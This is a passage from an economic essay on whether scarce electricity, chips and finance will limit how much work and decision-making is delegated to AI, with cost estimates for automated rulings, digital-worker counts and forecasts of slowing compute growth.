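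In another run, AI helped halve the cost of new nuclear plants. Nuclear power grew much faster, but it displaced renewables as well as coal and gas. Sterman and Turliuk also stress how long it takes to get inventions out of the laboratory, raise capital, win local consent and build supply chains. A better power station discovered by AI would therefore not benefit the grid for years.

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, ask more directly when efficiency outruns demand. The team, at the South Korean university KAIST, added AI computing to GCAM, a large model of energy, the economy and climate, and ran it for the United States up to 2050. With no gains in energy efficiency, AI data centres would use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. Chips improve by about 11 per cent a year in a "slow" case and by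 about 34 per cent a year until 2035 in a "rapid" one, which doubles performance every 2.34 years. The rapid case reduced electricity use to levels the researchers consider implausibly low, so they treat it as a stress test.

Varying the price elasticity between 0.2 and 1.2 changed electricity use by no more than 5 per cent. Income mattered far more. Assuming that demand for AI rises by 3.5 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income, instead of 2.5, made electricity use around 2050 about 150 per cent higher. The weak effect of price does not contradict the twentyfold example, because the runs that varied the elasticity held efficiency fixed and never made AI work ten times cheaper.

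Chips have recently improved at close to the rate in the rapid case, yet data centres' electricity use is rising fast, probably because demand is growing faster than in the model. In the run without efficiency gains, electricity use doubles between 2030 and 2050, so the amount of computing must double too, whereas the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 alone. The elasticities come from studies of other digital services, and the model counts operations, which leaves out better algorithms. The model is still right that efficiency has to keep improving, because electricity use starts rising again if the gains run out while demand continues to grow.

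### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

AI systems might themselves speed up efficiency gains, which the discussion so far has treated as arriving at a given rate. If a laboratory delegates its research to AI, the AI finds better algorithms, and these let the same processors run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. Each step in this loop reinforces the next, and none requires a new power station or chip factory. If the loop worked well enough, efficiency could raise the supply ceiling without any increase in physical compute.

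The main objection is that AI research also requires experiments. Researchers have to train and test models to learn whether an idea works, and a million more AI systems working as researchers would add no processors for those tests. They would also compete for processors with the experiments and with paying customers.

A small model shows what the dispute turns on. With the stock of chips fixed, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to e, and the yearly growth rate of e is

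c × e^(a − b)

where c is the starting growth rate, with e counted as 1 at the start. Each 1 per cent rise in research labour speeds up research by a per cent when compute for experiments stays the same. Each 1 per cent rise in e makes further gains b per cent harder to find. If a is greater than b, progress accelerates without new chips. If a is smaller, progress continues but keeps slowing. Suppose b is 0.7. By the time e has risen tenfold, it grows about 1.6 times as fast as at the start if a is 0.9, and about 0.6 times as fast if a is 0.5.

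Even this may be too generous, because it assumes that enough researchers can always make up for missing experiments. Suppose instead that research speed is the harmonic mean of labour and experimental compute. If both start at 1 and compute stays fixed, ten times as many researchers would raise the speed by 82 per cent, and no number of researchers could more than double it.

The answer therefore depends on how small an experiment can be and still be informative. If tests on tiny models reliably predict what will happen in large ones, better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and the objection is much weaker. If only runs near the size of the leading models are informative, compute remains the bottleneck. It is hard to tell from past progress which is true, because laboratories have usually expanded their staff and compute together.

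There is good evidence that laboratories are putting more AI labour into research. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers would pay, has recently doubled roughly every month. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, while OpenAI's compute has grown only about fourfold a year. So either the trend must slow soon, or the agents must take over compute now used for other purposes.

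More usage does not prove that research goes faster. In October 2026 Epoch AI asked whether AI could yet automate AI research, and answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". A November report in Epoch AI's *Publications* describes a test of six models, including the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, on real tasks from Epoch's work, in which none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. But Epoch's work is mostly analysis, and a model can fail as an employee and still find useful algorithms, so the test is weak evidence about the value of a. The slower growth of e in recent price data is also weak evidence, since shortages can hide technical gains.

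At present the loop probably adds to progress but does not sustain itself. If it were accelerating, the computing needed for a fixed task would fall faster even at a laboratory whose compute for experiments had stopped growing. This can't currently be observed at any leading laboratory, because they are all still adding compute.

### Which limits efficiency loosens

Where electricity is the limit, processors that do more work per watt allow more work to be delegated, but owners have to buy new processors to benefit. The limit therefore moves from the grid to chip factories and lenders. Better algorithms need no new equipment and increase the amount of work that can be delegated per gigawatt, per processor and per dollar. They ease the memory limit less if firms use the savings to run agents that read more material at once.

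Whether power and chips also become less scarce depends on demand. In the tenfold example at an elasticity of 0.7, compute use halves and the shortage eases. But customers buy five times as many tasks at a tenth of the price, so data centre owners' revenue also halves while their equipment debts stay the same, and finance becomes the limit. At an elasticity of 1.3, revenue and compute use both double, which reassures lenders but lengthens the queues for power and chips. Zhang and Zhang add that a model loses value whenever rivals improve theirs, even if it hasn't changed, so companies must keep investing to hold their position.

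Efficiency affects the volume of delegated work more than these shifts do. Suppose moratoria halved the additions to the world's compute, so that compute grew 1.8-fold in a year instead of 2.6-fold. If algorithms kept tripling the work done per operation each year, the supply ceiling would still rise 5.4-fold that year, compared with 7.8-fold without the moratoria.

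## How much computing a delegated function needs

People who hope that scarce compute will protect human influence usually assume that less compute means less delegation. Whether scarcity would limit the authority given to AI, as well as the amount of work it does, depends on how much compute a decision takes, which can be roughly estimated from public prices.

### A ruling and a working year

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $20 per million output tokens (the text it writes). Journal du Net's French comparison, *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5*, gives the same prices after Anthropic's November releases. Google charges the same for Gemini 4 Carbon from December, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

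Suppose a welfare agency gives the model a case file of 50,000 tokens, about a hundred pages, and gets back a ruling of 5,000 tokens. Reading the file costs 20 cents and writing the ruling costs 10 cents. A million such rulings cost $300,000.

Suppose an employer wants an agent to do the work of an office employee. If the agent writes 50 tokens a second for 2,000 hours, a normal working year, it produces 360 million tokens, which cost $7,200. The speed is a guess. It is lower than the roughly 107 tokens a second that Opus 5.5 can write because an agent spends part of its time waiting for other programs.

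The agent's reading can cost more than its writing. An agent works in many small steps, and at each one the model processes the whole record of the job so far. If each step adds 500 tokens to a record of 100,000, the agent takes 720,000 steps in the year. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text that the model has recently processed and stored, so rereading costs 2 cents a step and writing costs 1 cent. Over the year, rereading adds $14,400, bringing the total to about $21,600. At the full input price, the rereading alone would cost $288,000. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured eight models on software repairs and found that input tokens drove the cost even with stored text at a discount.

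A million rulings cost about as much as running fourteen agents for a year. Replacing ten million office workers with agents would cost about $216 billion a year, more than three times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

List prices also overstate the compute used. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates compute directly, at 100 billion to 600 billion arithmetic operations per token for GPT-5. It puts the capacity of the processors that OpenAI used for inference around September 2025 at about 10²⁵ operations a day. On those figures, a million rulings would have taken OpenAI's inference processors between one and five minutes.

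Simpler decisions take far less computing. Anthropic sells a small model, Haiku 5.5, for classification and similar work at $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written. If a social network had it read 1,000 tokens for each post, including the rules, and write a 20-token verdict, judging a billion posts would cost about $110,000. Lenders have scored applicants for decades with formulas that run on ordinary computers. A society could therefore hand over decisions about credit, benefits, job applications, police patrols and public speech with a tiny fraction of its compute, though it could not replace much of its workforce with so little.

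### Decisions that need more care

The 30-cent ruling comes from a single reading of the file with little reasoning, and a responsible agency would want more. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens before it writes, one run costs $2.30. The agency might run the case ten times and compare the results. It might also have a second model read the file and the full reasoning of each run, then write a 5,000-token critique of each, at 72 cents per critique. The ruling would then cost about $30, a hundred times as much as the simple version. If a caseworker costs the agency $40 an hour, that is still less than the cost of an hour of her time.

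Some cases also need investigation. Bai and colleagues found that agents repairing software used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code. The cost rises by a smaller factor, because most of the extra tokens are text the model rereads, which costs less per token. If an investigation used a thousand times the ruling's 55,000 tokens, and 95 per cent of them were reread text, the case would cost about $21.

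| Function handed over | Cost at list price |
|---|---|
| A billion verdicts on posts, small model | $110,000 |
| A million rulings, one reading each | $300,000 |
| A million rulings after investigation by an agent | $21 million |
| A million rulings with long reasoning, ten runs and critiques | $30 million |
| The work of ten million office employees for a year | $216 billion |

It is unclear whether the more expensive versions decide better. Bai and colleagues ran each agent four times on each of 500 problems and ranked the runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the most expensive runs often reopened and re-edited the same files. But these runs only happened to be long or short, so comparing them doesn't test whether deliberately longer reasoning, or a vote among ten runs, would improve a ruling.

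An agency can also estimate cheaply what a type of case will cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a single trial run costing eleven cents reduced the error in predicting an agent's spending on a new software task from 161 per cent to about 36 per cent. Unpredictable bills are therefore a weak reason not to delegate.

A shortage of computing affects the quality of delegated decisions more than their number. An agency that can pay $300,000 but not $30 million may keep delegating the same rulings to AI but leave out the repeated runs and the critiques, so the rulings would be worse.

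A different objection is that a shortage of compute also slows the training of better models. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, links the stock of compute to the share of tasks that AI can perform and to the number of "digital worker" equivalents available to perform them. If that is right, a shortage delays AI becoming good enough to take over a function. This matters more for work that AI still does badly than for decisions that consist of reading a file and applying rules, which existing models can already attempt. Neither quantity measures authority, since AI may be able to do a task that institutions still reserve for people.

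### How many AI workers the chips could run

The amount of compute determines how much work AI can do, and several researchers have converted compute into an equivalent number of human workers. Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI could produce by the number a person processes. It estimated OpenAI's output in two ways, from about 480,000 H100-equivalents of inference hardware and from the number of messages ChatGPT sends, and settled on about 19 trillion tokens a day.

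The number of tokens that match a day of human work is harder to estimate. If people think at 380 words a minute, they get through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and OpenAI could run the equivalent of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which would reduce the number to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to around 300 million. A third method, which compares processors with the computing power of a human brain, gives about 100,000. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the difference is about 70 times.

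*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), published on the personal website 01.me, gives an estimate of 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It assumes that an AI worker writes 57.6 million tokens a month, or 100 tokens a second for 160 hours, and that commercial services keep half their capacity in reserve. One of its methods divides the providers' yearly revenue, about $90 billion, by the cost of one such worker. This method counts the AI work customers paid for, which may be well below what the chips could do.

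The blog post *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, estimates that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already complete. At that rate, an H100 running all year would match almost nine full-time experts. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, if chips take three months to install. If all of them had done only this work, they would have matched about 140 million full-time experts, a number equal to roughly 4 per cent of the world's workers.

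If the stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it would match the whole world's workforce about three and a half years after the end of 2025. If moratoria held growth to 1.8-fold, that would take about five and a half years. Both dates assume that AI can do every job and that the compute per hour of work stays the same, and neither assumption is safe. According to the forum post *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, such forecasts depend on the number of tokens per unit of useful work, which is poorly measured. If harder jobs took ten times as much compute per hour, the first date would be 2.4 years later and the second almost four years later.

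### Who gets scarce compute

The developer first decides how much compute to leave for its customers. Anthropic runs its compute as one pool for training, research and customers, and does not disclose how it divides the pool. According to Tom's Hardware, at most 27 per cent of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and at least 66 per cent went on training, research and internal use. Moving a third of the compute used for training, research and internal use to customers would have increased the compute that served them by more than four-fifths. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. Customers did want more than they got, but how much they got also depended on Anthropic's choice to invest in future models.

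Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages because Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand. Developers have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, and Anthropic says it buys 12 to 18 months ahead.

Developers ration mainly by price and by speed. Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 at half price to customers who can wait for the answer, and at double price to those who want it up to two and a half times as fast, so the same ruling can cost 15, 30 or 60 cents. A benefits office can usually wait, so its rulings can run when processors would otherwise be idle. A programmer at a screen, or an agent in the middle of a long job, needs answers sooner.

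Subscribers who pay more get higher usage limits. In Anthropic's August price list, copied in ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, plans costing $100 a month or more include "priority access during high traffic", but the $20 plan does not. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude*, a Vietnamese article, reports that from 30 October verified subscribers to the $200 plan no longer have a limit on each five-hour session. They still have a weekly limit, ten times that of the $20 plan, so they get no more use per dollar but face fewer interruptions.

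A severe compute shortage would push AI out of high-volume labour first and out of cheap, consequential decisions last. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. If prices rose tenfold, the AI would cost $10 to $100, and many firms would go back to engineers. The 30-cent ruling would cost $3, and the agency would hardly notice. The careful ruling would cost $300, which is more than most agencies would pay, so they would probably choose the hasty version or a human.

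Such decisions take so little compute that governments don't need priority access to make them. They would need it for large-scale uses, such as analysing a whole population's communications every day or running cyber operations with thousands of agents. A government could get priority by contract or by law, which would leave less compute for everyone else during a shortage.

Scarcity concentrates AI in fewer hands in one respect, because firms that can sign contracts worth billions years in advance get the capacity and smaller ones take what is left. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found it harder to get capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they increasingly see it as a competitor. In a shortage, the owners of data centres can favour their own products. Two customers also accounted for about a fifth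 of Anthropic's sales in the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April finding that Claude's users tend to come from higher-income households.

This concentration of computing power affects large-scale work, such as AI research and the replacement of labour, more than it affects decision-making. A small town could afford to delegate its planning rulings at almost any plausible price of compute. Authority might still become concentrated if thousands of towns chose the same two or three models because they were good and cheap, but that could happen without any shortage of compute.

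### Other things that hold firms back

The argument so far assumes that customers would use more AI if they could get it. Two 2026 studies of programmers suggest that the scarce input is often human attention.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit users or tokens, so compute was free to the developers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

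The company reached the goal only in the tenth month, although it had no token limits and He and colleagues think its conditions were unusually favourable. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent on first using the tools, then grew with practice and doubled after roughly nine months of use. The gain was largest in newer code and very small in the oldest. Developers chose when to start, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and a pull request is a rough measure of productive work.

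Review became the bottleneck, as each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Within months, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that the company later had to reverse did not rise. The company relieved the bottleneck by letting machines do part of the checking and make some of the decisions. If a review resembles the rulings above, this took little compute compared with writing the code. A shortage of human attention can therefore slow the growth of volume for a time while speeding up the transfer of authority to machines.

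Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same kind of obstacle on a larger scale. Developers who used AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180 per cent, started 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to steps that people still perform, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. An elasticity that low means the two are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other.

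The standard formula for such cases shows how little extra compute would help. If AI and human effort count equally at the start and human effort stays fixed, output relative to the start is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort relative to the start. Tripling A raises output by 24 per cent, and no amount of AI effort can raise it by more than 26 per cent. Under these assumptions, a firm that had already tripled its AI work would gain almost nothing from more chips. It would gain from letting AI do some of the human steps, which changes the formula itself.

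Even OpenAI's employees took time to adopt its Codex agent. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the average employee spent less than 10 per cent of their tokens on Codex until August 2025, some months after its public release. Every department, including Legal and Recruiting, has since made Codex its main AI tool. OpenAI attributes the change to better models and new product features. That explanation suits a company that sells Codex, but it is plausible, because employees with access to so much compute had little reason to ration their use.

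Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion, but grew by less than half in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its products is close to saturation. Growth would also slow if the company had sold all its computing capacity. Events since the summer suggest that the shortage of capacity has eased, at least for Anthropic's customers. Anthropic relaxed the limits on its $200 plan in October and released Fable 5.2 in November at $8 and $40 per million tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. The evidence suggests that demand is growing more slowly than capacity, but it isn't conclusive, because more efficient models and stronger competition could also explain the lower price.

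### What would show that compute is the limit

The most direct way to test whether compute is holding people back is to remove a limit and see whether they use much more AI. For example, one could compare AI use among subscribers to Anthropic's $200 plan in the weeks before and after the session limit disappeared. Comparing similar firms with and without token budgets would test the same thing for organisations. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied suggests that the difference would be smaller in the first year than many managers expect.

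Developers' price lists offer another sign. If compute were the binding limit, the discount for waiting would shrink, because no processors would stand idle.

If compute limits delegation, a shortage should sharply slow software agents and other heavy users but leave rulings almost untouched. If a welfare agency could have AI decide a million cases for $300,000 and still pays people to decide them, the cost of computing is not the reason. More likely reasons are the law, fear of lawsuits, doubts about the quality of the rulings, or opposition from staff and claimants, none of which depends on the supply of power, chips or money.

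## How the limits act together, and whether they are removed

Large-scale AI work, such as running software agents in place of staff, needs power, chips and money at the same time. Suppose next year's grid connections could support 10 gigawatts (GW) of new data centres, the chip supply 8 GW and the available finance 9 GW. Companies would then build 8 GW, and chips would be the binding limit. If the supply of chips doubled, companies would build only 9 GW, an eighth more, because finance would then be the limit.

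The input that grows most slowly is not always the scarcest. According to a Stanford web page on AI compute, chip production grows by 45 per cent a year and energy capacity by 15 per cent. The page concludes that the supply of compute grows by 15 per cent, since compute "grows only as fast as its weakest link". That is true only once energy has become the scarcest input, and the world's stock of compute recently grew much faster, 2.6-fold in a year. Even if energy were the limit, 15 per cent more energy capacity and processors that do 1.3 times as much work per watt each year would together raise compute by about 50 per cent a year.

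### Forrester's attractiveness principle

Jay Forrester found a similar pattern in cities. From 1968 he worked with John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, on a computer model of urban growth and decay. In the model, cheap housing draws poor people to a depressed city until they far outnumber the jobs. Building more cheap housing draws in still more people, and living standards fall until nobody else wants to come. In a 1971 paper, Forrester concluded more generally that if a city relieves one pressure on its residents, people move in until other pressures have risen enough to stop them.

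This became known as the attractiveness principle. Attractiveness means the combined effect of everything that makes people come or leave, so a city with cheap flats and no work can be as attractive as one with good jobs and high rents. Forrester's conclusion about housing depends on disputable assumptions about who moves and why, but the principle requires only that people can move. Meadows (1989) applied it to Woodstock, a picturesque town in Vermont whose residents were fighting over a highway. She wrote that, on Forrester's principle, the only way to control growth is to control attractiveness.

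The principle describes the siting of data centres quite well. Texas attracted developers until it had an enormous queue, an audit and a governor-elect who had promised a moratorium. When New York bans new data centres for a year, companies look elsewhere, and the places they choose get the noise and higher bills. A local ban therefore mostly moves data centres and makes bans more likely in the places that receive them.

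*The System Archetypes* (Braun, 2002) turned the principle into a general pattern for managers, in which a growing activity meets several limits and the managers lack the resources to relieve them all, so they have to decide which is the most attractive to remove. Braun advises them to find out how the limits depend on one another before any of them restricts growth. The limits on AI depend strongly on one another, and a remedy for one shortage often worsens another.

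| Remedy | What it eases | What it makes scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines at the data centre | Grid connections | Turbines, air permits, finance |
| Prepaid contracts with memory makers | Chips | Finance |
| Loans secured on processors | Finance, while chips are scarce | Finance, once chips are plentiful |
| Better algorithms | Power and chips | Power and chips again, if cheap AI work attracts enough demand |

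The end of the chip shortage could start a shortage of finance. CoreWeave's cheap loans are secured on its Nvidia chips and depend on their resale value. If new memory factories relieve the chip shortage around 2028, that value could fall and the loans could end.

The next limit can also be worse than the one it replaces. In Forrester's world model, the forerunner of the one behind *The Limits to Growth*, a pollution crisis replaced the resource shortage and cut the population to a sixth of its peak within twenty years. Similarly, an AI industry with ample power and chips could borrow and build far more before investors lost confidence, which would make the crash larger.

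Forrester's principle implies that some limit will always be binding as long as there is a reserve of people, or of unmet demand, ready to come in. Growth need not stop, because the ceiling can rise tenfold in the meantime.

### Chips without a powered site

Companies arrange for chips, buildings and loans at different times, so a delay to one leaves the others idle. The Week reports a warning by Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant that AI companies could end up with too many chips and too few working data centres. In the same digest, Asa Fitch of The Wall Street Journal finds it curious that chipmakers have not raised the alarm. He suggests chipmakers may not be able to tell how many data centres are under construction and how many chips are idle.

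Delay is expensive because chips become obsolete even when they are not in use. At a cost of capital of 8 per cent, $100 billion of processors that can earn money for five years after delivery cost $25.0 billion a year. If the site opens a year late, the owner owes another $8 billion in interest and has only four years to earn the money back, so the yearly cost rises by 30 per cent to $32.6 billion. If lenders also respond to the delay by charging 12 per cent, the yearly cost rises to $36.9 billion, 47 per cent above the original $25.0 billion. The higher rate alone would have added only 11 per cent.

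The two limits can also reinforce each other. Late grid connections make lenders charge more (plus). Expensive finance reduces the building of power stations and transmission lines (minus), and having fewer of these delays connections further (minus). The loop is reinforcing because it has two minus signs, although each limit on its own belongs to a balancing loop. S&P downgraded Edged Compute's bonds after power lines came late, which shows that the first link exists. Evidence that expensive finance reduces the building of power stations is harder to find, probably because utilities borrow more cheaply than data-centre developers.

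### The argument that the limits only delay

People who expect scarcity merely to postpone delegation can argue as follows:

1. Power, chips and finance limit the speed of building. None of them is a fixed stock that runs out.
2. Scarcity raises prices, and high prices bring new supply.
3. Investors and governments will go on paying until the supply arrives.
4. Firms and governments will still want to delegate work when it does.
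5. No law or fixed resource will stop the expansion.
6. Delegation will therefore reach the same levels, only later.

Epoch AI's 2025 list of what a developer needs as it buys more compute supports the premise about speed, because people can build every item on it.

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented processors | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own processors | About half a year |
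| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power station | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new factory for the most advanced chips | 4 to 5 years |

But the wait grows with the size of the investment. A developer who wants ten times as much compute in each round waits longer each time, so growth slows. The premise rules out little more than a cap, so it allows this slowdown.

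The evidence on whether high prices bring more supply is mixed. TSMC announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion this year to expand its capacity, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, and its customers were still asking for more. That is about a thirteenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026, and only part of it is for AI. TSMC is one supplier among many, so the comparison does not show that it invests too little. Memory makers, however, have reasons to expand slowly even when prices are high. High prices do even less to increase supply when permits are scarce. Regulators do not approve a gas pipeline because electricity has become expensive, and angry customers may make approval less likely.

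Investors have so far provided the money the argument depends on. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion. If the trend continues, they will spend more than $1 trillion in 2027. But the trend cannot continue for long. Epoch AI calculates that once OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute, growing fourfold a year would require capital expenditure to more than double each year, even after allowing for cheaper chips. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, about 8 per cent of current world output. Epoch AI thinks this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

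Investors are more careful than some economic models assume. The GATE model implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI at once, but when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Governments could pay where investors would not, and Epoch AI's analysis of waiting times mentions an "AI Manhattan Project" as a way to shorten the waits.

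Demand for tokens looks strong at present. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that it has outpaced supply, even though supply was growing three- to fourfold a year. Most of the functions that AI might take over will still exist after a shortage. An insurer that cannot afford to automate its claims this year, for example, will have claims to settle next year. But demand during a shortage is poor evidence of demand after it, because customers who fear going without may order more than they need. More supply would not have removed the bottleneck at the software company whose reviewers could not keep up, because it already had unlimited tokens. Legislators may also use the delay to reserve some functions for people.

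The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimates that AI-related investment supplied about one percentage point of US economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025. That was almost 40 per cent of the total and more than investment in information technology contributed at the height of the dot-com boom. If customers for AI did not come, the whole economy would suffer, and lenders would become wary well beyond the AI industry.

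Human writing is the closest thing to a fixed resource. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum analysis from 2025, estimates that a model trained on the largest system of 2028 could use 1,400 trillion tokens of text. Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, most of it of poor quality. Developers can train on the same text several times, with little loss up to about five repetitions, or turn to video or synthetic data. A shortage of text would therefore slow the improvement of models, but firms could still use the models they have. No existing law would stop the expansion either, but the premise that none will is a political forecast, and voters in Texas and New York have already surprised the industry.

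Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises imply only that the supply ceiling will keep rising, and a ceiling that rises too slowly would slow delegation, not just delay it. The argument therefore also needs a premise about growth rates, and several forecasters expect the growth of compute to fall sharply within a few years.

### Forecasts of slower growth

Epoch AI based its forecast on the lengthening waits. Investors who are unsure of their returns will pay for a tenfold increase in compute, deploy the products and look at the revenue before deciding again, rather than multiply compute a thousandfold at once. Each tenfold increase also adds about a year to the time between planning and deployment. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace its compute would be worth $1 trillion around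 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to around 2035.

The later date is less certain than the mechanism. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold increases, so the extra waiting, if counted once, would postpone the trillion-dollar stock only to 2032 or 2033. The rest of the postponement depends on delays accumulating from one round to the next. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the effect may be only half as large as it assumed.

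Since then developers have grown faster than this forecast implied. OpenAI's president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and the largest single site has kept doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Colossus 1, which set the record in August 2024, took 122 days to build, against a usual one to two years. These facts count against the forecast for the near term, but they are little evidence about investments of $300 billion, which have the longest waits on the list.

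*Slowdown After 2028* reaches a similar conclusion by looking at cost. The largest training systems grew about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The amount of computing that a dollar buys grew only 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from spending more. If that continued, the largest system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The paper argues that nobody will pay $770 billion without a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but at that rate the next 2,000-fold would take until about 2050.

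One reader of the analysis estimated growth of 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, at which rate the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Part of the difference comes from chipmakers' profit margins, which would shrink if spending stopped rising. Another reader expected progress to be noticeably slower only in 2031 or 2032, because laboratories need time to make full use of the compute they have bought. The date of the slowdown has also become less certain since 2025. Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, so a system costing $140 billion in 2028 no longer looks extravagant. The calculation still applies whenever spending levels off.

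The world's total compute would respond more gradually. Suppose yearly purchases of compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year, processors last five years, and spending then stays constant while each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year. The total stock still grows 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second, and its growth doesn't fall to 1.4-fold until the fifth. This is why Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, even though it calls the present growth of compute unsustainable.

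Time is a further limit on training runs that money cannot remove directly. Epoch AI finds that training time for developers' leading models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, though it could happen anywhere from 2025 to 2029. If training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year and runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to about three- to three-and-a-half-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, which would increase demand for chips and power.

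The philosopher Toby Ord also expects appreciable slowing from 2027, but for a different reason. He thinks developers still have room to increase reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, perhaps a hundredfold in all. After that, he expects further gains to require much more compute. The method also works best on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Because his argument is about how much improvement each extra unit of compute yields, progress could slow as he expects even if power, chips and finance were plentiful.

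### If algorithms need compute too

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connect compute to the length of task that AI can complete. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is METR's time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the factor by which algorithms multiply the effect of that compute. E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises, and λ measures how strongly research responds to experiments. When E grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. Since the horizon and compute had both grown at constant rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the horizon does too.

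Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but not much in training method. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, flattening somewhat at the top. One common slope accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation within the families, and adjusting for how the larger models were trained raised the figure to 95 per cent. The researchers do not consider this decisive because it covers only two families.

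The forecast then uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI systems reach a one-month horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80 per cent success rate seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder milestones. A later exponential fit has since moved the trend date for a one-month horizon to September 2028, and OpenAI's spending has also grown quickly. Neither change tests the assumption that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, because compute growth has to slow first.

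If the model is right, the two factors of the supply ceiling, physical compute and the work each operation yields, are not independent. Suppose compute grows 1.4-fold a year because spending has levelled off. If algorithms still triple the work per operation every year, the ceiling rises 4.2-fold a year, which would only delay delegation that would triple each year without the ceiling. But if algorithmic progress falls in proportion to the growth of compute, from threefold a year when compute grew 2.6-fold to about 1.5-fold, the ceiling rises only about 2.1-fold a year, and delegation slows for as long as spending stays level.

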